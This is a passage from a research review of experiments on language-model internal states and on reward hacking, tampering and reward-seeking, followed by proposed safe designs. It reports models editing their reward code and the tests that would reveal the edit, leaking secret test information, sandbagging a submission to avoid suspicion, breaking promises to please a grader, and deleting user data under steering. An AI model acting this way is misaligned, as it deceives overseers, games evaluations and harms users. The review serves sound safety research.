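The researchers next rewrote the descriptions so that a person named Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits had about as much effect as steering during the model's own visits (1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much in the three models tested). The effect should have been smaller if the model remembered a bad zone as a place where it had felt bad itself.

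When Maya and the model both visited zones in the same conversation, steering the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than steering Maya's. But steering changed the model's prediction of Sam's choice at least as much as it changed the model's own choice, although Sam had never visited either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mostly treats the feeling as a property of the zone, so that anyone would want to choose the good one.

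Choosing between the zones does not require a self-reflective concept. James Olds's rat kept returning to the place where it had received brain stimulation, and it needed only a concept of the place. The models likewise needed only to represent one zone as better. The steering changed an internal state, but a model could value or avoid the zone without representing that state as its own.

### How training connects feeling to choice

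Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages. The first version had learned only to predict text, and the second had also learned to imitate sample answers. The third had gone through direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The last had also undergone some reinforcement learning.

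All four versions processed the same conversations with the same steering. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the first version and still small in the second. It grew mainly during preference training and fell slightly in the final version. But the pattern that separates good feelings from bad ones was almost the same in the first version as in the last.

So the model could represent good and bad before it used that representation to choose. This resembles Byrnes's distinction between having a concept and wanting what it stands for, with preference training serving as credit assignment. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model may learn that positive representations go with preferred answers. They point out that reinforcement works similarly in animals, where people do not take it as evidence that pleasure and pain are unreal. But this kind of learning isn't evidence that the model feels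 anything either, because training could connect a representation to a choice with or without any accompanying experience.

### Removing a bad state

The zones test how a model responds to places where it was in a given state. Berg and Kaiser also let OLMo-2-32B act on its state directly. They told the model it was in a technical configuration session and steered it for two turns so it could observe how its writing changed. They called the steering an "adjustment" without explaining what it did.

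The researchers then gave the model tools to apply the adjustment to its next response, clear any adjustment from its next response, and write a status note. Over eight turns, they repeatedly asked the model how things were going and let it use the tools. They applied no steering on the first turn. From the second turn onwards, they applied the steering unless the model removed it. They ran 200 conversations in each condition.

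| Steering | Share of steered turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random | About 7% |

The model was much less likely to steer itself toward positive states. On the first turn with tools, it applied full-strength positive steering to itself in 13.5 per cent of conversations. In conversations where the researchers had imposed no steering, it tried the tool 10 per cent of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against a general drive to wirehead in OLMo-2-32B, but it is limited because the model had only two turns to learn what the adjustment did, and an assistant may avoid an undocumented tool out of caution.

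Caution might also make a model more willing to clear an adjustment than to apply one, but caution does not explain why the model cleared negative steering five times as often as random steering. The model may have disliked the state. Or it may have noticed the dread in its last reply, judged that something had gone wrong, and reset itself as a routine fix. Berg and Kaiser did not separate the effects of the model's text from those of its hidden state in this experiment.

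The model needed some idea of what the reset tool was for, but the prompt explained that the tool cleared adjustments to the model's processing. A learned aversion to bad states, or just to gloomy text, could then be enough for the model to use it. To look for a richer self-reflective concept, the researchers could ask the model in advance, when neither the steering nor the gloomy text was present, whether to protect it from a state it had been in earlier. They could also offer it a tool that reset a different model. If it used both tools equally often, its aversion would not be specific to its own states.

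OLMo-2-32B sometimes removed the steering and denied having any personal experience in the same reply. The denial is weak evidence that it felt nothing, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Removing the steering does not prove that the model felt something either, and Berg and Kaiser leave open whether it did.

### Choosing from forty states

Black and Bloom (2026), in *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, gave models a much wider choice, letting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B steer themselves with 40 vectors. They did this in a hackathon at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Some vectors stood for emotions or ways of thinking, such as "calm", "focused" and "creative". Others stood for real drugs, invented drugs or odd traits such as an obsession with goblins. Black and Bloom warn that they did most of the work in two or three days and that parts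 are rough.

When the models could experiment freely, both most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious". These words also describe a good assistant, so the models may have been responding to the names. In a placebo version, where the tools did nothing, models still often acted intoxicated.

But the smaller model's choices also depended on the steering itself. It picked negative states such as "melancholic" about three times as often when the tools worked as when they were placebos. This could be a preference for unpleasant states, but a simpler possible explanation is that steering a model towards melancholy makes it more likely to produce related words, including the name of the tool.

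Black and Bloom also tested whether the models could identify a state. They steered a model during a stretch of conversation in which its replies were blank, switched the steering off, and asked it to choose the right description from ten. When they cleared the traces of steering from the larger model's cache, it performed at about chance. With the traces left in place, it gave the right description a probability up to 14 percentage points higher. The smaller model gained about 8 points. The models could not have relied on their own text, because they wrote nothing under steering.

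Lederman and Mahowald's objection to a similar experiment also applies here. A trace left by steering the model towards calm might make the word "calm" more likely without the model recognising that it had been calm. The result shows that information about the state survives and affects the answer, but not that the model used a concept of its own past state to find the answer.

In about 1,000 attempts at school-level maths problems, neither model used the tools to steer itself unless the prompt required it. When use was required, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's barely changed.

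Results differed in a test of frustration, in which a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, even correct ones. The smaller model then steered itself in up to 68 per cent of conversations when the user was sarcastic, but in only about 10 per cent when the user was neutral or aggressive. The larger model rarely steered itself. Both mostly chose states such as "focused" and "creative", but the smaller model's second most common choice was "dumbed down", which it had never picked when experimenting freely.

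If an unpleasant internal state had led the model to use the tool, as a bad day might lead a person to drink, an aggressive user should probably have had as much effect as a sarcastic one. The model may instead have been continuing a kind of story in which someone who is mocked takes something to cope. It could also have chosen "focused" in order to answer better, which would require having a concept of focus and expecting the tool to change the model's own focus. The models often gave no reason before using a tool, so their transcripts don't show which explanation is right.

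### Pain without escape

A state may be bad without motivating an agent to remove it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pattern in language models that represented pain specifically. They compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They found one that separated pain from these other subjects in all 25 models they tested.

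The pattern was more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering. The activity fell when the researchers rewrote the insults so that users insulted themselves. This suggests that the pattern distinguishes the model's own situation from the user's. But the researchers measured it just before the model replied, so it could also represent the pain of whoever speaks next, which would be useful for writing a story about someone in pain.

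To study behaviour, they steered three Qwen 2.5 models with the pain vector and made them choose between two buttons. The models usually pressed a button described as relieving their pain, even if it also harmed the user, and they did so more often with the pain vector than with random vectors. Further tests pointed to an explanation other than an attempt to escape. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive option when there was no mention of relief.

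| Destructive option and its alternative | No steering | Random vector | Sadness vector | Pain vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

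Adding a promise of relief lowered the photo button's share of choices from 75 to 55 per cent. When a button offered relief with no drawback and the alternative did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm more than it prompts the model to escape.

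The steered model did not clearly prefer harm either. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button for both on 52 per cent of prompts. It answered factual questions as accurately as before, so steering had not made it generally incapable. The effect depended on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended heavily on which button came first.

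The model chose to delete the user's photos about as readily as its own weights, although deleting the photos would do nothing to end its own state. A failure to avoid destructive options explains both choices without assuming that the model wished to stop existing, had a concept of pain, or planned to end its pain.

Tagliabue and colleagues also gave OLMo-2-32B the reset tool from Berg and Kaiser's experiment. The model removed the pain vector on 2 to 5 per cent of turns and random vectors on 7 to 9 per cent. It had removed the general negative vector much more often, but in separate runs that are not strictly comparable. The difference may mean that the pain vector and the general negative vector capture different kinds of bad state. Animals that cannot escape pain sometimes stop trying, even when an exit later appears, and Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pain vector may produce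 something similar. They also consider that it may overload the model's decision-making.

There is little reason to expect ordinary insults to have the same effect as steering. The pain pattern was active when users insulted or manipulated the model, but in 560 choices after such conversations, the unsteered model never pressed the button that deleted the user's photos. Even if the pattern works somewhat like pain, these experiments do not show that the model feels pain. Steering might lead the model to play a character in pain, or activate a concept of pain without causing pain.

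### Training a model to describe its feelings

Before the button experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues had to change how the models described themselves. The original 32-billion-parameter model denied having feelings in answer to all eight test questions about its state. After training on 1,684 examples meant to remove this habit, it gave no denials. Because developers can alter a model's self-description this easily, neither a denial nor a claim of feeling is good evidence by itself.

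A language model's self-description can reflect how it behaves. Lederman and Mahowald mention an experiment in which researchers trained models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency when asked. In that experiment the change in behaviour came first, but a change in self-description might also change behaviour. For example, a model that learned to describe itself as having feelings might infer that shutdown or modification would harm it, and start to resist them.

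The button experiment hints at what a model without the usual denials prefers. Without steering, the retrained model chose to delete its own weights only 5 per cent of the time when the alternative did nothing. This might be self-protection, but the model also avoided deleting other things, such as another model's weights. The experiment did not compare the retrained model's choice with the original model's, so it cannot show that the retraining made the model more protective.

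A direct test would train one copy of a model to say that it has feelings, a second to deny it, and a third to express uncertainty. Researchers would then offer each copy choices about its own shutdown and modification, without mentioning feelings, and ask it to make the same choices for another model. If the first copy resisted shutdown for itself but not for the other model, its new self-description would have changed its motives in a way that a general aversion to deletion could not explain. Even then, it might be acting as it expected a character with feelings to act, though its resistance would matter to anyone who wanted to switch it off, whether or not it felt anything.

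## Whether language models pursue and tamper with their own reward

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, its reward comes from a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or another language model. Because language models are trained on text that describes this process, they could form a concept of their own reward and come to pursue more of it. But a model can score well, and even cheat, without having reward as a goal.

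| Behaviour | Example | Does it require a reward concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, or reward hacking | A program playing a boat-racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race | No |
| Altering the scoring process, a form of tampering | A coding model edits the tests that will check its work | Only if it plans the edit in order to raise its reward |
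| Wanting reward, or reward-seeking | A model works out what its grader will reward and does it for that reason | Yes |

Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The boat program hacked its reward although it had no concept of reward. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it, if it solves a problem properly because it judges that the grader would probably notice expected answers written straight into its program. Its developers get the behaviour they wanted, but they may not when the model thinks that nobody is checking.

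### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first work out when controlling the measurement of reward beats doing the task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that always produces a measured reward of 1 is always available, and honest work brings at most r on average, with r below 1. Controlling the measurement forever yields a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible, where γ is the discount factor. Working honestly for one step and controlling the measurement from then on yields at most r + γ/(1 − γ). That is lower by at least 1 − r, so an agent that maximises measured reward never does the honest work. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the first plan yields 10 and the second at most 9.2.

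The proof identifies the most rewarding behaviour, but a model may not learn it. To test whether models do, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

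When Llama's own grade set its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades on this task exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades exceeded quality by only about 0.20 even when they set the reward.

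In the proof, the agent must choose between honest work and manipulation, but the models in the experiment could answer well and still give themselves full marks. Mistral did roughly that in arithmetic, where it got about 75 per cent of answers right while inflating its grades. Llama's poor summaries are better explained by the lack of any reward for good ones.

The results also don't show that the models wanted reward. Both self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so a model could not tell from it that its grade counted in only one of them. The models stumbled on tampering when they happened to give high grades, which training then reinforced.

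A toy project shows that self-grading can shape a model even when training does not directly reward high grades. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a very small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose a reward from 0 to 9 for each of its answers, mostly to questions about itself. Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, but the rating determined how strongly training reinforced the answer. The 60 runs produced very different models. Some claimed feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one had learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. We would not predict such variety from a single aim of getting more reward alone, though many different answers could have earned a 9.

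### From editing a reward function to cheating in ordinary tasks

Africa and Ting gave a model control of its reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an earlier experiment that tested whether a model would take that control uninvited. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear about politics and progressing to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

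The model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Minor forms of gaming had therefore generalised to tampering that nobody had trained. But the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8 per cent of trials, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wireheading drive.

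Newer models cheat in more ordinary circumstances. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking has also caused incidents outside the laboratory.

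Mythos must have had some concept of an evaluator to reason as it did. It is less clear whether it was pursuing a high score for its own sake, or was trying to finish the task and predicted that someone might object to its method.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues' own experiment is based on the idea that a reward-seeker should behave differently if it comes to believe that its grader wants something different. They could not just state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward this choice.

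The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader had a particular preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, because the models being trained might have copied that response. Most of the preferences concerned trivial programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

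One problem remained. A model that learns that graders like single quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. So the researchers always gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader wanted single quotes and users wanted double, and another copy to believe the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used single quotes:

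gap = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of answers with single quotes when the grader supposedly prefers them, and p₂ is the share when users do. A positive gap (p₁ − p₂) means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mainly to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

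They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European Union law. If later versions had only become better at absorbing the documents, all the gaps should have widened.

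The growth was clear in short programming problems but mixed in two of the other task sets that the researchers examined closely.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. They asked o3 to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, when it could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often o3 broke its promise after training on the documents.

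| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it stopped, then made the promise and broke it. The same difference appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

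The late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Most of the effect came from the opposite belief, that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task done.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result might reflect a poor set-up. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence that Olmo does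 not seek reward, and the method cannot yet rule out reward-seeking in a model.

A model that sides with the grader might want the approval of something outside itself without caring about the reward signal, just as Byrnes's imagined agent wants someone to press a button without caring about the wire behind it. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy" for this reason. A model might also seek approval only as a means, for instance to avoid retraining that would change its values. Højmark and colleagues' test cannot distinguish these motives, since all of them lead the model to do what it thinks the grader rewards.

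### Whether having the concept is enough

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on one of two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as often hacking its reward, and the other described it as never doing so. Models trained on the first set became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. The second set did not have this effect. Further training with standard methods removed the most serious behaviour.

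Both sets of documents taught the concept of reward hacking, so the concept alone did not produce the behaviour. The models probably learned how Claude is said to behave and acted to match, as a person might live up to a reputation. This differs from learning that hacking brings reward and wanting the reward. Højmark and colleagues' documents avoid this problem because they describe only what graders and other parties prefer, not how Claude behaves.

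The results from o3 suggest the same. Even the early version could learn from the documents what its grader rewarded, but this belief affected its promises much less than the late version's. In Byrnes's terms, reinforcement learning seems to have attached more value to a concept that the model already had. Højmark and colleagues examined whether the late version was just better at applying what it had read to a new task, but thought this did not account for the results.

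### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training does not necessarily teach a model to value pleasing the grader, because the model can also earn reward by learning a separate skill or trick for each kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

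For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 training attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, it can practise a trick for each kind 1,000 times. If they cover 5,000 kinds, it gets only two attempts at each, too few to learn most tricks. Working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so this strategy gains an advantage as variety increases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model, finds that enough variety can make such reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at first.

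Variety in training tasks also favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic, because they carry over from task to task. More importantly, it favours doing what the user intended, which earns reward in every task with a good grader. In those tasks, a model that follows the user's intentions and a model that seeks reward would score equally well, so variety alone would not favour either. When a grader rewards something nobody intended, the reward-seeking model scores higher, and training can then favour it.

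Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing tests without checking how they did it. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then gave them the documents about programming style, which never mentioned editing tests. In one style choice, the altered gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The altered Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Learning one way to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

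### Habits that happen to score well

Perhaps these models are not aiming at reward and have just learned habits that tended to score well. This is close to Turner's view that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward. The habit explanation is plainly right about the boat program, and it is enough to explain the inflated grades in Africa and Ting's experiment. A coding model that always skips difficult tests could also be repeating a learned habit.

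The model o3 chose different quotation marks depending on what it believed about the grader. A fixed habit cannot explain this, and training had not rewarded the model for using single quotes in one imaginary world and double quotes in another. The behaviour fits a model that aims to satisfy the grader and uses new information about how to do so.

Someone who favours the habit explanation could reply that the habit is more general. Coding tasks often contain clues about what the tests check, and a model that regularly looks for such clues and follows them will score well. It might do the same with a preference it remembers from the documents. But a routine that finds out what any grader rewards, and picks new actions to match, works much like an aim. The remaining disagreement is about how far the behaviour extends, since a habit might operate only in tasks that resemble training, while an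 aim could also lead a model to do things it had never practised.

Studies of models' internal activations suggest that a representation of the grader helps produce the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. A habit could also use such a representation, but it would then require at least a concept of the grader.

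Meinke thinks current models do generalise as reward-seekers. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded them for hacking into that company, so he concludes that they took new actions in pursuit of a high score. However, a model that had learned to finish tasks by any available means could have done the same thing without pursuing a high score. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case where finishing the task and scoring well require different actions. The o3 promise test is such a case when the grader rewards honesty, and the late version usually left the task unfinished there.

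Some aims also resemble reward-seeking without being about reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make the other motives in the family plausible. For example, a model might want to be deployed and treat high scores as a means to that. It would seek reward during training but have no reason to raise its reward signal afterwards.

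### Whether the evidence applies to brain-like agents

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models are a poor guide to the brain-like AGI he has in mind. When a language model does something skilful, he thinks about 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI, in his view, would act skilfully because it wanted to carry out a plan, and that want would come from its reward signals.

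Byrnes's reason is that a language model turns what it observes into what it does. If the next word in its training text is "sorry", training makes the model more likely to write "sorry". A brain doesn't work this way. Someone who sees a stranger queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will queue only if they want some. People do imitate others, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, and that this motive also comes from reward.

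He illustrates the difference with rough, partly invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on feedback from people or other models to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Almost all the improvement comes from imitation. Reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, including the kind and honest behaviour it learned from human text. A brain-like AGI would have no such starting point, so Byrnes expects it to be far more ruthless than current language models.

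The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Reward-based training makes the proof 300 times more likely. This is a tiny part of the total change, but it turns something the model almost never does into something it does often. Selection among existing behaviours could also make reward-seeking common, and the o3 results suggest that it did. Byrnes's argument weakens as language models depend more on reward, and he accepts that his rule of thumb may fail if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning. He says concern about deception should then increase, and cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

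Even then, language models would differ from his imagined agent in two ways that affect how readily they come to want reward. They know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so "finders keepers" limits their desire for it less than it would in a brain-like agent that learned about its reward signal late. But most language models stop learning from reward when their training ends, while the brain-like agent would keep learning from it throughout its life and could come to want to tamper with it at any time.

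The experiments with o3 are therefore most useful for testing a part of Byrnes's theory that does not depend on brains, the claim that reward can attach value to a concept of where reward comes from. They indicate little about how strong the resulting desire would be in an agent that learned its concepts in a different order and kept learning.

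## Designing agents that model themselves

Before an agent can plan to raise its own reward, it needs a concept of the reward, some value attached to that concept, and a way to act on it. Designers can try to remove any of these, write a different kind of reward function, or try to produce an agent that wants them to keep correcting it. Byrnes has proposed or examined most of these options, and he writes in *The technical alignment problem* that nobody, including him, knows how to solve the problem.

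### An oracle with no concept of itself

Byrnes once hoped to remove the self-reflective concept altogether. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he proposed an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) whose world-model gives the oracle itself no special place. It would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge dataset, such as the whole internet. An oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico might learn from news stories that the computer houses an AI project, but it would never conclude that it is that project.

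Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists has no reason to preserve itself or manipulate anyone. People would ask such a system for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. It might describe a scientist combining two therapies, which people could then try. To build the system, programmers would mark some variables as part of the world-model and others as information about the program, and stop the two from mixing. They would also have to look for subtle leaks. For example, if the computer takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, a system with access to a clock could discover something about its own hardware.

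Byrnes thought that even a good world-model would not infer the self on its own, because no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective. One reader replied that knowing you affect the world helps you predict it, so two of Byrnes's three examples could well become self-aware. The reader added that nobody could tell in advance whether a system would. Byrnes conceded that it was also unclear whether his remaining example, an idealised program that searches for the best predictor of all its data, would become self-aware.

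In Byrnes's own scenario, once the oracle had found a cure for cancer, newspapers would report on the famous oracle in Mexico, and the oracle would have to model this machine to predict the news. If it were then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico would consult their oracle. It would then have a detailed concept of itself and lack only the knowledge that the concept was about itself. As a precaution, Byrnes suggested asking the oracle what would happen in a world without AI oracles.

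The oracle could connect its answers with events in the world only if it knew both what it had computed and what happened as a result. Removing every trace of the results from its data looks hopeless. A reader who had worked for an advertising company recalled that the company removed personal details from its data to comply with European law, then found it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes therefore wanted to keep the oracle from knowing about its own computations.

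This would also make the oracle somewhat less competent. It could not use reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns from its actions needs to know which actions are its own. Two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes added that it is useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. For example, a forecaster who remembers that a belief came from a certain newspaper can drop the belief if the newspaper turns out to be unreliable.

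By then he thought self-unawareness was unnecessary. If programmers fix the training data in advance, each correction applies to a prediction the system has already made, so training does not push it to make future data easier to predict. He later became less confident in this argument and has since lost enthusiasm for the whole approach.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues focus more on removing goals from AI than on removing self-knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and whose only action would be to state probabilities. One part would generate explanations of the data, and another would estimate the probability that a given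 answer to a question is right. It would keep no memory between questions, so it would have nowhere to store a goal.

The system might still work out its situation from the wording of a question. Bengio and his colleagues would avoid mentioning the AI in the question where possible, or ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a panic that ruins it, while one that it will survive could keep its customers calm. Either forecast would be accurate, so the system would in effect choose whether the bank failed.

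Imaginary premises bring a problem of their own. The probability of A given B is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If the system's data rule out B, this becomes 0/0, and no answer counts as wrong. A system with a hidden aim could then give whatever answer served that aim, so the designers would reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes training the predictor on data that labels verified facts as facts and records everything else as something somebody said. "Red is the best colour" would enter the data as a fact about a speaker, which gives the predictor no reason to copy the speaker's preferences. The training signal would also never depend on what happens after the predictor answers, so it would gain nothing by making its own predictions come true, as a footballer could by predicting that his team will lose and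 then playing badly.

Before releasing an answer, the system would compare the probability of harm if it released the answer with the probability if it didn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working, but estimates a 30 per cent chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

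To make this estimate, the predictor must model the effects of its own answers, so it needs something close to a self-reflective concept. Unlike Byrnes's safeguard, LawZero's design removes the motive to use this concept to pursue a goal. This is possible because a system can know exactly how its answers change the world without preferring one change to another.

The designers also have to show that training will not produce a hidden preference by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dangerous predictor is improbable under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. To cause serious harm despite the check on its answers, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly rewards that pattern.

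The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect this. The system favours short explanations by halving an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit of description. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make an explanation 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable at the start. This penalty protects people only if the hidden instructions don't also improve the predictions. If they made the data 1,024 times more probable, they would exactly cancel the ten-bit penalty.

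A predictor cannot run a laboratory or a company by itself. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and his colleagues propose using another copy of the predictor to block dangerous steps, and suggest that the predictor could also check the actions of other companies' agents. Byrnes doubts that AIs without preferences about the future can compete with AIs that have them. If he is right, a safe predictor will help mainly by restraining agents that other people build.

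### Keeping reward out of reach

Designers can let an agent understand its reward but compute the reward somewhere the agent cannot reach. Africa and Ting found that their models inflated their own grades less when the grades did not set the reward. They warn that a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades to win people's trust or to influence whether its developers deploy it.

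*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares training an AI with rewards to training a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but a full-grown grizzly can simply take the fish. A cage that holds the cub is poor evidence that it will hold the adult, particularly if nobody has ever seen an adult. Similarly, an AI might be able to take control of its own reward, because the computer that stores the reward is part of the world the AI acts in. People have so far defeated every conventional safeguard that developers have put on AI systems.

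In 2021, Byrnes called cybersecurity one of the less promising options. In *The technical alignment problem*, he leaves out the possibility of completely preventing a highly intelligent and motivated agent from manipulating the process that updates its values, because he considers it unrealistic. He says little there to defend this judgement, but it fits his other arguments. Even if its code were protected, an agent could pressure the people who supply its reward or steer credit assignment by choosing what to think about.

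Developers also want AI to do AI research. A system doing that work has to understand training software much like its own, and often edit it, so developers would be giving it the knowledge and some of the access it needs to tamper with its own training.

Even a temporary barrier can be useful, because it gives the agent time to learn to care about other things before it can reach its reward.

### Locking the value of reward

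Another way to weaken the motive is to set the learned value directly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests finding an agent's concept of "the reward signal itself" with tools that inspect its internals, then locking that concept's value at neutral. Credit assignment would still change the value of everything else.

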